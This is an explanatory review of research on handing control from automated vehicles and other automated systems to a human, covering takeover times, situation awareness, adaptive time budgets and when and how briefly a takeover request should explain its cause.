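# Explaining an Automated System's Decisions to the Person Who Takes Over Control

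## What happens when an automated system hands control to a person?

A handover is the transfer of control from an automated system to a person. Cars, ships, aircraft, drones and software agents can all stop partway through a task, usually because they have met conditions they were not designed for. The person who takes over, the receiver, may be a driver, a pilot, a remote operator, or an office worker using a software agent. The receiver may have only seconds or minutes to act, and may have been doing something quite different until then. What the system should tell them at that moment is a question for human factors (the study of how people work with machines), cognitive science, artificial intelligence and law. Most of the experiments use driving simulators, and a car gives the clearest example.

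### Roadworks at 100 km/h

A car drives itself along a motorway at 100 km/h while the person in the driver's seat reads. The car has Level 3 automation, which means the driver may stop watching the road but must take over on request. Ahead, workers have closed the lane. The car's software cannot steer through the closure, where the painted markings end, cones slant across the road, and traffic merges into the next lane.

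The system must first detect that it is about to leave its "operational design domain", the conditions in which it is designed to work. These conditions can be very narrow. Drive Pilot, the Level 3 system that Mercedes-Benz sold in the United States, was limited to certain highway sections in California and Nevada, in clear daylight, at no more than 40 mph (Jacobs, *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*). Level 3 trials in Shanghai exclude roads with roadworks (City News Service, *A Big Leap in Chinese Autonomous Driving Has Arrived, With Caveats*).

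When the car detects the limit, it issues a takeover request, a signal for the driver to take control. Studies also use the term "request to intervene", and some laws use "transition demand". The driver looks up from the book, finds the road, works out what is happening, and then brakes or changes lane. If the driver does nothing, the car performs a fallback manoeuvre, such as stopping in its lane. This requires a lot of hardware. Auto.cz's *BMW udělalo krok zpět od autonomní jízdy levelu 3* describes how Drive Pilot duplicates its steering, brakes, power supply and some sensors, so that the car can still steer and slow down after a single fault.

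At 100 km/h a car covers nearly 28 metres every second. If the driver spends ten seconds looking, reading and thinking, the car travels about 280 metres.

An explanation could help most while the driver is working out what is going on. Human-factors researchers call this understanding situation awareness, which Mica Endsley divided into three levels. The first is perception, in which the driver sees cones, missing markings and a lorry alongside. The second is comprehension, in which the driver understands that the lane is closing and the lorry occupies the only way out. The third is projection, in which the driver predicts that the car and the lorry will reach the gap together at their present speeds, so it would be better to brake now. A driver can easily have the first level without the other two.

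Some researchers use the levels of situation awareness to decide what a message should contain. *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (2022) reports an online experiment with 340 licensed US drivers. One group received explanations with perception information only, a second also received comprehension information, a third received both plus projection, and a control group received no explanation.

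The people who take over may not think in these levels. *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* reports interviews about control takeovers on highly automated ships. Endsley's model came up independently in four of the nine interviews with designers, but the navigators never mentioned it or anything resembling its stages. The model may still be right about what a navigator needs to know, but a message that covers all three levels could match the designer's understanding of the job better than the navigator's.

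The person taking over also has a mental model of the system, which is a working idea of what it does, why, and where it fails. If the dashboard shows "lane markings end ahead", a driver who knows that the car steers by the painted lines will see at once why it is about to stop steering. A driver who thinks the car follows a map or the vehicle in front may read the message as information about the road and leave the car to steer.

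### Planned, urgent and silent handovers

How much the system can explain depends on how early it detects the roadworks. If the car's map lists them, the handover is planned, and the system can announce it kilometres ahead, giving the driver time to finish the page. If workers put the cones out that morning and the sensors detect them only at close range, the handover is urgent. The handover is silent if the software mistakes the cones for the edge of the lane and drives on without asking the driver to take over. The driver then has to notice the failure to know that the car depends on them.

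*From Awareness to Intent* (2026) describes silent failures as cases where the warning comes very late or never, so the driver must detect the problem and respond alone. Experimenters stage these failures in simulators. In *The Effects of Driver Coupling and Automation Impedance on Emergency Steering Interventions* (2020), the automation steered around all eight obstacles that participants met in their first nine trials. In the tenth, it either ignored an obstacle or swerved towards oncoming traffic when there was no obstacle. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) covers Level 2 automation, which the driver must supervise all the time. In every automated trial, the automation failed silently and steered towards a possible side collision with a motorcycle. The experimenters had warned these participants that the system might detect objects falsely.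 Owners whose cars have behaved well for months are probably more like the participants in the 2020 study, who had just seen the automation avoid eight obstacles.

In a silent handover, the system can't explain the problem because it hasn't detected one. As a remedy, *From Awareness to Intent* tests a continuous display of what the car detects and what it is about to do, which gives the driver a chance to spot the system's mistakes.

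When a system does send a request, the request may be only an alert. In the emergency-steering experiment, the dashboard showed "TAKE OVER CONTROL" after the car had avoided an obstacle and returned to its lane. The message gave no reason, but the driver probably didn't need one because the obstacle was already behind the car. At the roadworks the danger is still ahead, so a driver who sees only "take over" has to search the whole scene for it. "Lane markings end ahead" is a very short explanation that gives the driver a cause and a place to look.

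### Why the receiver is badly placed

The classic account of the problem, psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), draws mostly on process plants, with some examples from flight decks. Bainbridge observed that designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody knew how to automate. This removes the easy parts of the operator's job and makes the hard parts harder.

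One reason is that physical skills fade without practice. An experienced plant operator moves a process to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, whereas a novice overshoots and the process swings back and forth. An experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may be a novice again when they take over. If a person has to step in, something has probably gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual.

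The other reason concerns what the person knows about the current situation. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to see how the process was behaving. Someone who must act at once has only minimal information. This part of the argument applies to cars better than the part about skill, at least while Level 3 drivers still do most of their driving by hand. The driver with the book can still steer well but doesn't know what happened on the road in the last few minutes.

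Bainbridge drew on vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective watch on a nearly eventless display for more than about half an hour, so telling people to keep watching is not enough. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Automation can also hide a problem by compensating for it until it no longer can, which is why Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously".

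*Ironies of Automation* also argues that people following advice react more slowly, and in a less coordinated way, than people who can work out the steps themselves. A takeover message that tells the person what to do therefore has this drawback even when the instruction is correct. Bainbridge based this argument on other people's studies and on industrial experience, and the paper reports no new experiment.

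Later researchers named this difficulty the out-of-the-loop problem and began to measure it. In *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, Kaber and Endsley (1997) write that people whom automation has removed from direct control miss changes, trust the computer too much, and lose situation awareness and manual skill. In one of their cases, the autopilot of a Boeing 747 over the Pacific compensated for a failing engine, so the crew did not notice the failure. When the compensation ended, the jet fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it.

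Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested the idea in 1995. Their participants worked on a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to reach decisions, and then the system failed. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. How much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept while the program was working, and the most likely cause of the loss was the shift from active work to passive watching. This was a laboratory navigation task, so the results can't be used to estimate how many seconds a driver would lose at the cones. They do support the mechanism, and the measure is useful for a report about explanations because the delay was in deciding what to do.

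Automation can still improve performance while it works. Kaber and Endsley had thirty students clear coloured boxes from a screen before the boxes reached the centre, at ten levels of automation from manual to fully automatic. The students let the most boxes through when they worked by hand. They cleared more boxes when the computer helped carry out their choices, but fewer when it also helped generate the options. The researchers recommended intermediate levels, which keep the person involved. Level 3 driving, by contrast, is attractive because it lets the driver disengage from driving.

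Better engineering may even make the problem worse. In *From Here to Autonomy*, Endsley (2017) argues that as a system becomes more autonomous and more reliable, its operators lose situation awareness and are less likely to be able to take over when needed. Endsley calls this the automation conundrum and applies it to aviation, robotics and cyber operations as well as to cars.

### What would make the explanation a good one

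An explanation has to make up for some of that lost awareness, and researchers in different disciplines judge it by different tests. Suppose the car shows "roadworks ahead", and the driver looks up, sees the cones and merges in time. Human factors researchers would say the message worked because it helped the driver act. Cognitive scientists would ask whether the driver understood it, since the driver may have merged correctly while believing that the car would go on steering afterwards.

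AI researchers ask whether the explanation was true. Perhaps low sun had blinded the camera and the roadworks were a coincidence. In that case, the message was useful but gave the wrong cause for the handover, and it will mislead the driver the next time the sun is low and the road is clear. A complete account of the camera's readings would be true but would not help a driver travelling at 28 metres a second.

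Lawyers need to know whether the message let the driver meet their duties, and whether a court could later use it to judge fault. Liability can depend on a single takeover request. City News Service reports that under Chinese rules adopted in 2025, the carmaker bears the main responsibility while the system is active, and drivers are liable only if they fail to respond to such a request.

### Where handovers happen in 2026

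Carmakers are pulling back from Level 3 driving systems in Europe. BMW offered its system, Personal Pilot L3, from 2024 to mid-2026, for slow traffic on approved stretches of German motorway at up to 60 km/h. Mercedes-Benz raised Drive Pilot's top speed in Germany to 95 km/h but left the system out of this year's revised S-Class and EQS. Stellantis shelved its own programme in 2025. In an April 2026 analysis, S&P Global blames high costs, limited usefulness, weak demand and slow regulation. The trade site FleetPoint, in *BMW and Mercedes are pausing eyes-off Level 3 autonomy*, also cites the difficulty of the handover, because the car must detect the hazard, alert the driver and keep driving safely for several seconds in conditions it may not handle well. The carmakers' own public reasons are mostly commercial, so it is hard to tell how much the handover problem influenced their decisions.

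The retreat may not be permanent. United Nations rules now allow Level 3 at up to 130 km/h where national law has adopted them, which would cover the car in the roadworks example. Neither German maker sold a system that fast. Reports of Mercedes's plans conflict. Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz* reports that the company is developing a 130 km/h successor with no announced date. Motor1's *Mercedes Was 'Too Early' On Hands-Free Driving* reports that it is skipping to Level 4, where the car needs no human supervision within its operating limits.

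China is moving cautiously towards Level 3. Its industry ministry approved the first two models on 15 December 2025. People's Daily's *China makes significant progress toward commercial application of autonomous driving* gives their limits as 80 km/h on designated fast roads in Beijing and 50 km/h in congested traffic in Chongqing. Drivers may look away briefly, but the car issues a takeover request if they close their eyes for long, leave the seat or unfasten the belt. The driver's behaviour can therefore trigger a handover, as can road conditions. People's Daily's *中国の自動運転技術の商業化応用に向けた決定的な一歩* (2026) reports that, as of February, ordinary buyers could not get these cars and only the pilot operators could drive them, though members of the public could book a ride. The people taking over control are hardly typical motorists, so their performance may be a poor guide to how an ordinary driver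 reading a book would respond.

A second batch of approvals was under way in October, according to Global Times' *Volkswagen secures L3 testing permit as China-Germany auto innovation co-op grows* (2026). China's mandatory safety standard for Levels 3 and 4 takes effect on 1 July 2027. The standard's rules on notifying and training users go further than the UN's, according to Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety* (2026).

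Far more drivers use Level 2 automation. The same Global Times report puts its penetration among Chinese passenger vehicles at 70.5 percent, and S&P Global expects advanced Level 2 systems to spread much faster than Level 3 until 2030. Tesla's supervised self-driving system, newly available in the Netherlands, is a Level 2 system. Interia's *BMW i Mercedes wycofują się z flagowego projektu* points out that its drivers must take over in a dangerous situation even when the car does not signal a problem.

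## How long does a person need to take control safely?

The time a driver needs depends on what counts as taking control. Looking up at the road is the quickest step after a takeover request. The first deliberate movement of the wheel or brake pedal usually comes two to four seconds after the request. Rebuilding situation awareness, which includes working out where the other vehicles are, takes about ten seconds, and settling back into steady steering can take forty. These steps overlap, so a driver may well brake before understanding the scene.

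The car determines the time budget, which runs from the takeover request to the moment the system can no longer handle the situation. The driver has to take in any explanation within that time, as well as look, think and steer.

### The first control action

Takeover time is the time from the request to take over to the driver's first deliberate input. A common threshold for a deliberate input is two degrees of steering or 10 percent of the brake pedal's travel, because smaller inputs may be accidental or may only steady the car.

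*Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) reviewed 25 studies. According to *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), those studies allowed drivers an average of 6.37 seconds to take over, and the drivers responded in an average of 2.96 seconds. Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants and found a similar mean of 2.72 seconds. The averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and the longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

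Drivers take longer to take over when they have more time. *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Ayoub, Du and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier meta-analyses in which each extra second of warning adds 0.2 to 0.3 seconds to the takeover time. People with time to spare check their mirrors and adjust their seat before they touch the controls. The average of 2.72 seconds therefore partly reflects how fast drivers thought they had to be, since most of the experiments involved urgent takeovers.

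In the 129 studies, drivers holding a device took 1.33 seconds longer on average to take over. Drivers responded about a second faster the second time they took over than the first. They also responded about 1.4 seconds sooner to a request with sound or vibration than to a purely visual one, though only a handful of studies made that comparison.

Eriksson and Stanton also tested non-urgent takeovers. They asked 26 drivers to read a newspaper or monitor the system, then resume control when the car prompted them. The drivers took much longer than the published averages, and times varied more among those who had been reading. Individual times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, according to The Engineer's *UK team flags importance of transition time for driverless cars*. In the University of Southampton's *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), the researchers advised designing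 for the whole range of times, not just the average.

This advice is sensible because the slowest drivers are the most likely to crash. The published averages may even leave out some of them. Zhang and colleagues point out that participants who never reacted had no takeover time to include in the average. They also warn that their analysis can't show what time budget would be safe.

### Five seconds or seven

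The best-known comparison of time budgets is a 2013 experiment by Gold, Damböck and colleagues, reported in *Take over!*. They put 32 BMW employees in a moving-base simulator at 120 km/h and gave them a visual search task on a tablet. They told participants the automated system was flawless and needed no monitoring. After about 14 minutes, the vehicle in front swerved aside to reveal a crash blocking the lane. Half the participants got the takeover request five seconds before they would have hit the crash, and the other half got it seven seconds before. A separate group drove the same route manually.

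Drivers given five seconds to take over first braked after 2.06 seconds and first steered after 2.27. Those given seven seconds first braked after 3.10 seconds and first steered after 3.65. They used the two extra seconds partly to decide what to do and partly to carry out the manoeuvre.

The quicker takeovers were worse. Drivers with five seconds' warning relied more on the brake and checked their mirrors and blind spot less. Three of them were so overwhelmed that they made needless full stops or swerved onto the hard shoulder. Only a minority in either the five- or seven-second group looked over their shoulder, and even drivers with seven seconds produced about three times the acceleration forces of those who had been driving by hand all along. Peak acceleration averaged 6.81 m/s² with five seconds and 5.67 m/s² with seven, a difference that was not statistically significant with groups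 of 15 and 13. The experiment therefore gives stronger evidence that automation worsens the manoeuvre than that seven seconds' warning fixes the problem.

Seven seconds became the usual takeover budget in later experiments. *Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, 2026) reports that Mercedes-Benz gives its drivers ten seconds. Some regulations also set a minimum.

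### Knowing what is around the car

A driver can brake after two seconds without understanding the situation, so researchers need to measure understanding separately from reaction time.

In one method, the experimenter stops the simulation without warning, hides it, and asks what was there. Lu (2020), in *Human Factors of Transitions in Automated Driving*, used a version of this with video clips of traffic. Thirty-four people watched clips lasting between 1 and 20 seconds. After each one, they rebuilt the scene on a screen, placing the cars where they remembered them and indicating which were faster or slower than their own. Their knowledge of how many cars were present improved with longer clips and levelled off somewhere between 7 and 12 seconds.

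Those times may not apply exactly to driving. The driver with the book may need longer, because he has to find the road first, while the viewers were looking at the traffic from the first frame. But he may also need less time, because the viewers were trying to memorise every car and a driver approaching roadworks can ignore most of them.

Lu then added hazards. Thirty-two people watched similar clips, some of which showed a car ahead slowing to a standstill, and chose whether to do nothing, brake, or steer left or right. With nine seconds of viewing, they chose correctly in only 75 percent of the hazardous scenes. In the one-second clips, the hazard kept viewers from looking at the rear-view mirror, so they knew less about the traffic than they did in clips without a hazard. A driver who looks up and sees cones may similarly fail to notice the lorry alongside.

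In a live probe, the experimenter asks a question such as "is there a car on your left?" while the person is still driving, so the scene doesn't have to stop. The experimenter records whether the answer is right and how long it takes. However, answering is an extra task, and the driver learns from the question where to look. It would also be hard to fit many questions into a seven-second handover.

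Eye tracking records where the driver looked and in what order, without anyone having to question the driver. However, people can look straight at a vehicle and fail to register it.

Questionnaires have the opposite problem, because drivers can't report what they never noticed. Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025), in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, combined ratings after each handover with eye tracking across 466 takeovers in a Delft simulator. Drivers responded faster when their situation awareness was higher, especially when the response was reflexive. Takeover quality depended more on spare capacity (the gap between what drivers can do and what the task demands), so drivers can apparently understand the situation and still be overloaded.

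Researchers also infer awareness indirectly from the quality of the takeover, such as how hard the driver braked or how close the car came to a collision. But a driver can keep a large distance from an obstacle by braking violently, which can endanger the car behind. Drivers can also avoid a collision by luck. In the BMW experiment, the researchers had left the middle lane empty, so a driver could swerve into it without looking and not hit another car.

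Speed is the weakest evidence of whether a message helps a driver take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reports that in some studies drivers put their hands back on the wheel about equally fast in different takeover scenarios, perhaps because the movement is largely a reflex. A message could also improve a driver's understanding without making them faster. Zhang and colleagues found that requests indicating where the hazard was did not shorten the average takeover time, but noted that such requests might still lead to better takeovers.

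### Steady steering

Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) studied how drivers perform after taking control in *Transition to manual*. They analysed data from 37 experienced drivers on a simulated motorway at about 70 mph. In one drive, the automation switched off every six minutes. In another, it switched off whenever the driver had looked away from the road for ten seconds. The drivers then steered by hand for a minute while the researchers recorded, in five-second intervals, how much the car wandered in its lane and where the drivers looked.

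Drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering, whether the automation switched off at a regular interval or because they were looking elsewhere. After roughly the first ten seconds, drivers steered more steadily if the handover had come at a regular interval. The researchers think these drivers were expecting it. That may be right, but the other drivers' distraction could also account for some of the difference.

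For the first forty seconds after taking control, drivers still drive worse than they will a minute later and would be poorly prepared for a second problem. They need less time to avoid an obstacle, since drivers in other experiments changed lanes successfully in far less than forty seconds.

### The roadworks, second by second

At a steady 100 km/h, the car in the roadworks example covers these distances after the request:

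| Time | Distance | What the driver can probably know |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 83 m | That something is wrong ahead, and perhaps that there are cones. The average driver has just touched the controls. |
| 7 s | 194 m | Roughly how much traffic is around. In Lu's clips, this knowledge was only starting to level off. |
| 10 s | 278 m | Where most of the nearby vehicles are, though the driver may still choose the wrong manoeuvre. |
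| 40 s | 1,111 m | What the traffic is doing and how the car is handling. Steering is steady again. |

The table combines results from different experiments to describe one imaginary driver, so it is only a rough guide. It still shows that there is little time for a spoken explanation. At an ordinary 150 words a minute, a ten-word sentence takes four seconds, during which the car travels 111 metres. If the sentence starts at the same time as the takeover request, the average driver will have braked or steered before it ends.

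With a seven-second time budget, the car is 194 metres from the cones when the request sounds and 83 metres away when the sentence ends. With forty seconds, it would still be a kilometre away when the sentence ended, which is one reason researchers have tested earlier explanations.

### Computing an adaptive time budget

If drivers and situations vary this much, a single fixed time budget will be too short for some and needlessly long for others. Liang and colleagues' review of 100 articles lists experiments with recommended budgets ranging from 5 to 15 seconds. The recommendations differ partly because researchers define success differently. Researchers in one study concluded that ten seconds was both safe and efficient, while older people in another preferred 45 seconds over 15.

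The reviewers propose that the car should calculate the budget for each handover:

time budget = predicted takeover time + takeover buffer

The buffer is the time left for braking or changing lane after the first control action. In ten of the reviewed experiments, the recommended time budget left an average buffer of 6 seconds after an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. Most of the recommended budget therefore comes after the first control action, which is the moment takeover-time studies measure.

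The reviewers also argue that a time budget can be too long, since drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm. They hypothesize that outcomes improve as the budget grows and then slowly decline, and they call for experiments to quantify this relationship.

*Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) estimates the buffer using the same Delft experiment that supplied the awareness ratings. Fifty-seven drivers aged 18 to 72 approached a collision in their lane at 100 km/h. Each took over nine times, once in each combination of three traffic densities (0, 10 or 20 vehicles per kilometre) and three side tasks. In the side tasks, drivers watched a moving blue box and pressed a button when its position matched the current target, the previous one or the one two steps back, depending on the task. The request to take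 over always came seven seconds before impact, as three beeps and the words "Please Take Over!".

Nobody crashed, but denser traffic made all six outcome measures worse, including braking, steering, perceived risk and the feeling of having had enough time. Harder side tasks affected only three. Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Dominates*, found something similar in another simulator, where the type of hazard affected the takeover more than conversation or a memory task did. Pedestrians led to longer and more variable manoeuvres than crashed vehicles did. Although none of these side tasks involved holding a book, the results suggest that road conditions may be a better guide than the driver's state of mind to how much time a car should give.

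After each takeover, the Delft drivers used a slider to show how much more or less time they would have liked, up to ten seconds either way. The researchers added this figure to the seven seconds to get a preferred budget, then subtracted the driver's actual takeover time to get a preferred buffer. The median buffer was 6.35 seconds for drivers who had taken over quickly and 5.30 seconds for slower ones. Under the resulting rule, the car adds 6.35 seconds to a predicted takeover time of three seconds or less, and 5.30 seconds to a longer one.

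If the car predicts that a driver watching the road will need two seconds, the budget is 8.35 seconds, so the request must come 232 metres before the cones. For a driver with a book and a predicted time of four seconds, the budget is 9.3 seconds, and the request must come 258 metres before the cones.

In between, the rule can give a slower driver less time. A predicted takeover time of 3.0 seconds gives a budget of 9.35 seconds, but a prediction of 3.1 seconds gives only 8.4, which leaves the driver about 26 metres less in which to take over. The researchers also fitted a straight line to the preferred budgets (0.86 times the median takeover time, plus 6.14 seconds), which has no such drop and might be the better choice.

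Their rule predicted drivers' preferences with an average error 13 percent lower than a fixed seven seconds did. That is a modest gain for a rule derived from those preferences, and no driver has yet been given a time budget set by the rule. The researchers also report that the benefits of a longer buffer level off at five to six seconds. But every driver had seven seconds in total, so only those who reacted within one second had a six-second buffer. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of extra time from the effect of being quick to react, and it couldn't test a buffer longer than seven seconds.

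The prediction is another weak point. According to Ayoub and colleagues, one earlier model, built on six simulator experiments, had a typical error of 0.81 seconds and explained less than half of the variation in takeover times. They trained their own model on group averages from the 129 studies, after removing the 19.79-second result as an outlier. Removing an outlier is statistically reasonable, but a model trained on averages can't identify an individual driver who will need twenty seconds.

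An adaptive budget also depends on detecting the problem early. If the cones come into sensor range at 100 metres, the car can give the driver at most 3.6 seconds, whatever it predicts about the driver. Liang therefore limits the method to planned, low-urgency handovers and leaves sudden ones to automatic fallback manoeuvres.

### How far the numbers can be trusted

Almost all of these figures come from simulators. Only five of the 129 studies in the meta-analysis used a real car. Drivers in a simulator know they can't be hurt, which may make them respond more slowly. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an effect may have the same direction on the road even if the number of seconds differs.

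Reactions appear faster in the main set of road data. In 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers recorded during tests in California, each company's average reaction time was between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds. But the vehicles were experimental, and the people at the wheel were presumably watching the road because that was their job.

Drivers' expectation of a request is probably a bigger problem than the use of a simulator. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people went through several experimental conditions, and people get faster with practice. The Delft drivers knew that a request was coming, and it arrived within a minute of the automation starting. Someone who has read undisturbed for an hour, on the fortieth uneventful trip, has much less reason to expect one. The BMW experiment came closer to this situation, with a single request after about 15 minutes.

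Age seems to affect takeover time less than one might expect. The BMW participants averaged under 28, and simpler simulators tend to attract students, but the Leeds and Delft samples were older, and the meta-analysis found no consistent effect. It did not cover how well older drivers took over, and recommended testing people over 80.

All of these numbers are for cars. There is little comparable data for ships or aircraft, where the person taking over may have minutes instead of seconds but also has more to catch up on. The methods should transfer well enough, since Endsley originally developed the freezing technique for fighter pilots, but the time people need will have to be measured again.

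## When should the explanation be given?

Suppose the car's map lists the roadworks, so the car knows thirty seconds ahead (833 metres at 100 km/h) that it will have to hand over. It could explain why immediately, while the driver is still reading, with the takeover request, after the driver has taken control, or only if the driver asks. In experiments, drivers prefer early notice, and there is some evidence that they take over better after it. It is much less certain that the reason also has to come early.

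### Thirty seconds or fifteen

*Why Do I Have to Take Over Control?* (Wiehr, Hirsch and colleagues, 2021) compared early and late explanations. Twenty-three German-speaking drivers aged 21 to 29 sat in a simulator and played a number puzzle on a tablet while the car drove itself through a city towards roadworks. Each drive included one other hazard: a driver swerving between lanes, a car that stayed in the left lane, a slow driver who braked suddenly, or a lorry with a loose load. Fifteen seconds before the roadworks, the car beeped. The participant then had to pause the game, take over and press a paddle on the steering wheel to confirm.

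Every participant tried four versions of the handover, in varying order. Two included a spoken notice thirty seconds before the roadworks, which asked the driver to watch the road and said that a handover request would follow in fifteen seconds. Two included a spoken explanation. In the drive with the swerving car, for example, the explanation warned of an erratic red car that had changed lanes three times in ten seconds, said its driver might be ill or drunk, and told the participant to take over before the construction zone.

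| Version | 30 s before the roadworks | 15 s before | Mean rank (1 is best) | Time pressure (out of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beep only | – | Beep | 3.61 | 6.57 |
| Explanation at the request | – | Beep, then explanation | 2.83 | 5.53 |
| Early notice | Notice | Beep | 1.87 | 2.48 |
| Early notice and explanation | Notice and explanation | Beep | 1.70 | 5.35 |

Thirteen participants ranked the combination first, and eight chose the notice alone. Nobody ranked the bare beep first, and 16 ranked it last.

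Early notice improved the mean rank by 1.74 places without an explanation and by 1.13 with one, and both gains were statistically significant. Explanation improved the mean rank by 0.78 places without early notice and by only 0.17 with it, and neither gain was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The experiment therefore supports early notice much more clearly than explanation.

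The interview responses are consistent with this. Nine people said the beep alone was too fast, too sudden or too pressuring. An explanation straight after the beep helped two people focus but distracted others. One of them knew at the beep that it was time to take over, but then "forgot because the explanation distracted me". Thirteen people said the combined message made them feel prepared, focused or reassured, but eight, including some of the same people, found it too long or too detailed. One participant preferred the notice alone because it let them assess the situation for themselves.

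The ratings of time pressure suggest that the explanation made participants feel more rushed. They were by far the lowest for the notice alone, and adding the explanation raised them almost to the level of an explanation at the request. Wiehr and colleagues tested only whether the four ratings differed overall, so the comparison between the notice with and without the explanation is tentative. The versions differed significantly only in time pressure, not in trust or the other kinds of workload.

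The published results cover what people liked, but not how quickly or safely they took over, and a driver may well like a reassuring message that makes the takeover worse. The sample was also small and young, because the pandemic closed the researchers' university before the study reached its planned 48 participants. The versions with early notice gave drivers twice as long to prepare, so the experiment can't separate the value of being told from the value of having more time.

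### Does early notice improve the takeover?

Studies of two-stage warnings provide better evidence on performance. In these warnings, one message directs the driver's attention to the road and a later one asks for action. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond mere take-over requests*, tested a "monitoring request", which asked drivers to pause what they were doing, watch the traffic and prepare for a possible takeover. According to *Optimal Time Intervals in Two-Stage Takeover Warning Systems*, drivers who got this request took over faster, and kept more time between themselves and a collision, than drivers who got only the takeover request. The same article cites another experiment in which two-stage warnings improved situation awareness and reduced stress.

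Longer warnings may help in a similar way. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites a study in which drivers had the best situation awareness with 16 to 30 seconds' warning.

A monitoring request only gives notice, though, and could work without explaining the cause. The evidence for putting more into the early message is weaker. Wiehr and colleagues cite an experiment in which early sounds and images about a suitable manoeuvre led to faster responses and left more time before a collision. Those drivers learned what to do, but not why the car was handing over control. A car that has thirty seconds should use them to get the driver's eyes on the road, and any explanation should be short enough not to interfere.

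### How many words fit?

The English version of Wiehr and colleagues' explanation has 35 words, which take 14 seconds to say at an ordinary 150 words a minute. When the explanation followed the beep, the roadworks were 15 seconds away, so the driver had one second of silence. The researchers chose 15 seconds partly because earlier work suggested that drivers need 12 to 15 seconds to look up, take hold of the controls, confirm and glance at the mirrors, all of which the driver had to do while listening to the explanation.

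The word order made this worse because the English text ended with the construction zone, which set the deadline. At that speed, the driver would hear about the zone roughly a second before reaching it.

The study ran in German, so the real timings will have differed somewhat, but the combined message has the same difficulty. In English, the notice is 15 words long, and the explanation brings the total to 50. That takes 20 seconds to say, and there are only 15 seconds before the beep. Either the German recording was faster or shorter, or the beep came late. Eight people complained about the length.

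A simple formula gives a limit for a message that comes before the request:

maximum words = 2.5 × (seconds until the request − seconds of silence the driver needs)

If the notice begins 15 seconds before the request and the driver gets five seconds of silence to look around, the notice can be at most 25 words long. The five seconds are a design choice, and no experiment has established the right figure. Wiehr and colleagues' notice is well within the limit, since its 15 words take six seconds and leave nine seconds of silence.

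A message that comes with the request has to be much shorter. Drivers first brake or steer 2.72 seconds after the request on average, so a message that ends by then can have six words. That is enough for a trigger cue, a few words naming what caused the request, such as "Lane closed ahead, lorry on left." The most useful words should come first because many drivers will act before the message ends. Anything longer, such as a reason explanation (why the car can't steer without lane markings), has to come before or after the request.

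A six-word explanation may be worth giving with the takeover request. *The role of take-over cue informativity in interrupted take-over requests* cites earlier experiments in which naming the required action sped up the takeover and describing the hazard improved situation awareness, as measured by eye movements. Given these results, the distraction that Wiehr and colleagues' participants reported seems to be more a problem with the 35-word message than with explaining at the time of the request.

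A takeover request can omit the explanation even when there is time for one. *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* reports a simulator study in which the driver's seat reclined during automated driving and the car told participants whether they were allowed to sleep. The spoken takeover request has 15 words in English and takes about six of the 30 seconds available. It gives only the instruction and the deadline, so a driver who has just woken up still has to find out what is wrong. Replacing the second sentence with a trigger cue would make the request no longer, but the driver would lose the countdown.

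Designers should time the finished recording instead of relying on the word count, because German words are longer on average than English ones and a synthetic voice can speak at almost any speed. Even at 200 words a minute, the 35-word explanation would take more than ten seconds.

### After the takeover

An explanation given after a takeover doesn't compete for the driver's attention while they are taking control, but it can only prepare them for the next takeover.

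Körber, Bengler and Prasch (2017), in *Why Do I Have to Drive Now?*, tested explanations of takeover requests with forty people in a driving simulator. Each person went through three takeovers, some with a more obvious cause than others. Half got an explanation of each request, and the rest got none. Bairy and Fränzle (2023), in *Optimal Explanation Generation Using Attention Distribution Model*, report that the explanation came 14 seconds after the request.

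The people who got explanations felt more strongly that they had understood the system and the reasons for the takeovers. Their acceptance of the system was no higher, and explanations had no overall effect on trust. After the takeover caused by roadworks, however, people who had heard the explanation trusted the car less than before, while trust in the other group stayed the same.

Perhaps the participants had assumed that a self-driving car could handle roadworks and now knew that it couldn't. If so, the explanation worked, because a driver who expects the car to handle roadworks is the driver most likely to keep reading instead of taking over. A designer who judged the explanation by trust alone would have counted this as a failure. The participants also felt that they understood more, but people can feel that they understand a system while being wrong about it.

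Fourteen seconds may also be too soon, because drivers in the Leeds simulator were still steering unsteadily at that point. If the reason is only meant to prepare the driver for next time, the car could give it once the road is quiet. The car could also split the message, giving a cue at the takeover request and the reason later, as Matsuo and colleagues have studied.

Explanations given before an event seem to raise trust. In *Look Who's Talking Now*, Du, Haspiel and colleagues (2019) compared cars that explained an action before taking it, explained it afterwards, gave no explanation or asked the driver for permission. Trust was higher when the explanation came first, but not when it came afterwards. Neither kind of explanation significantly reduced anxiety. Du and colleagues cite Körber's experiment as further evidence that late explanations don't build trust.

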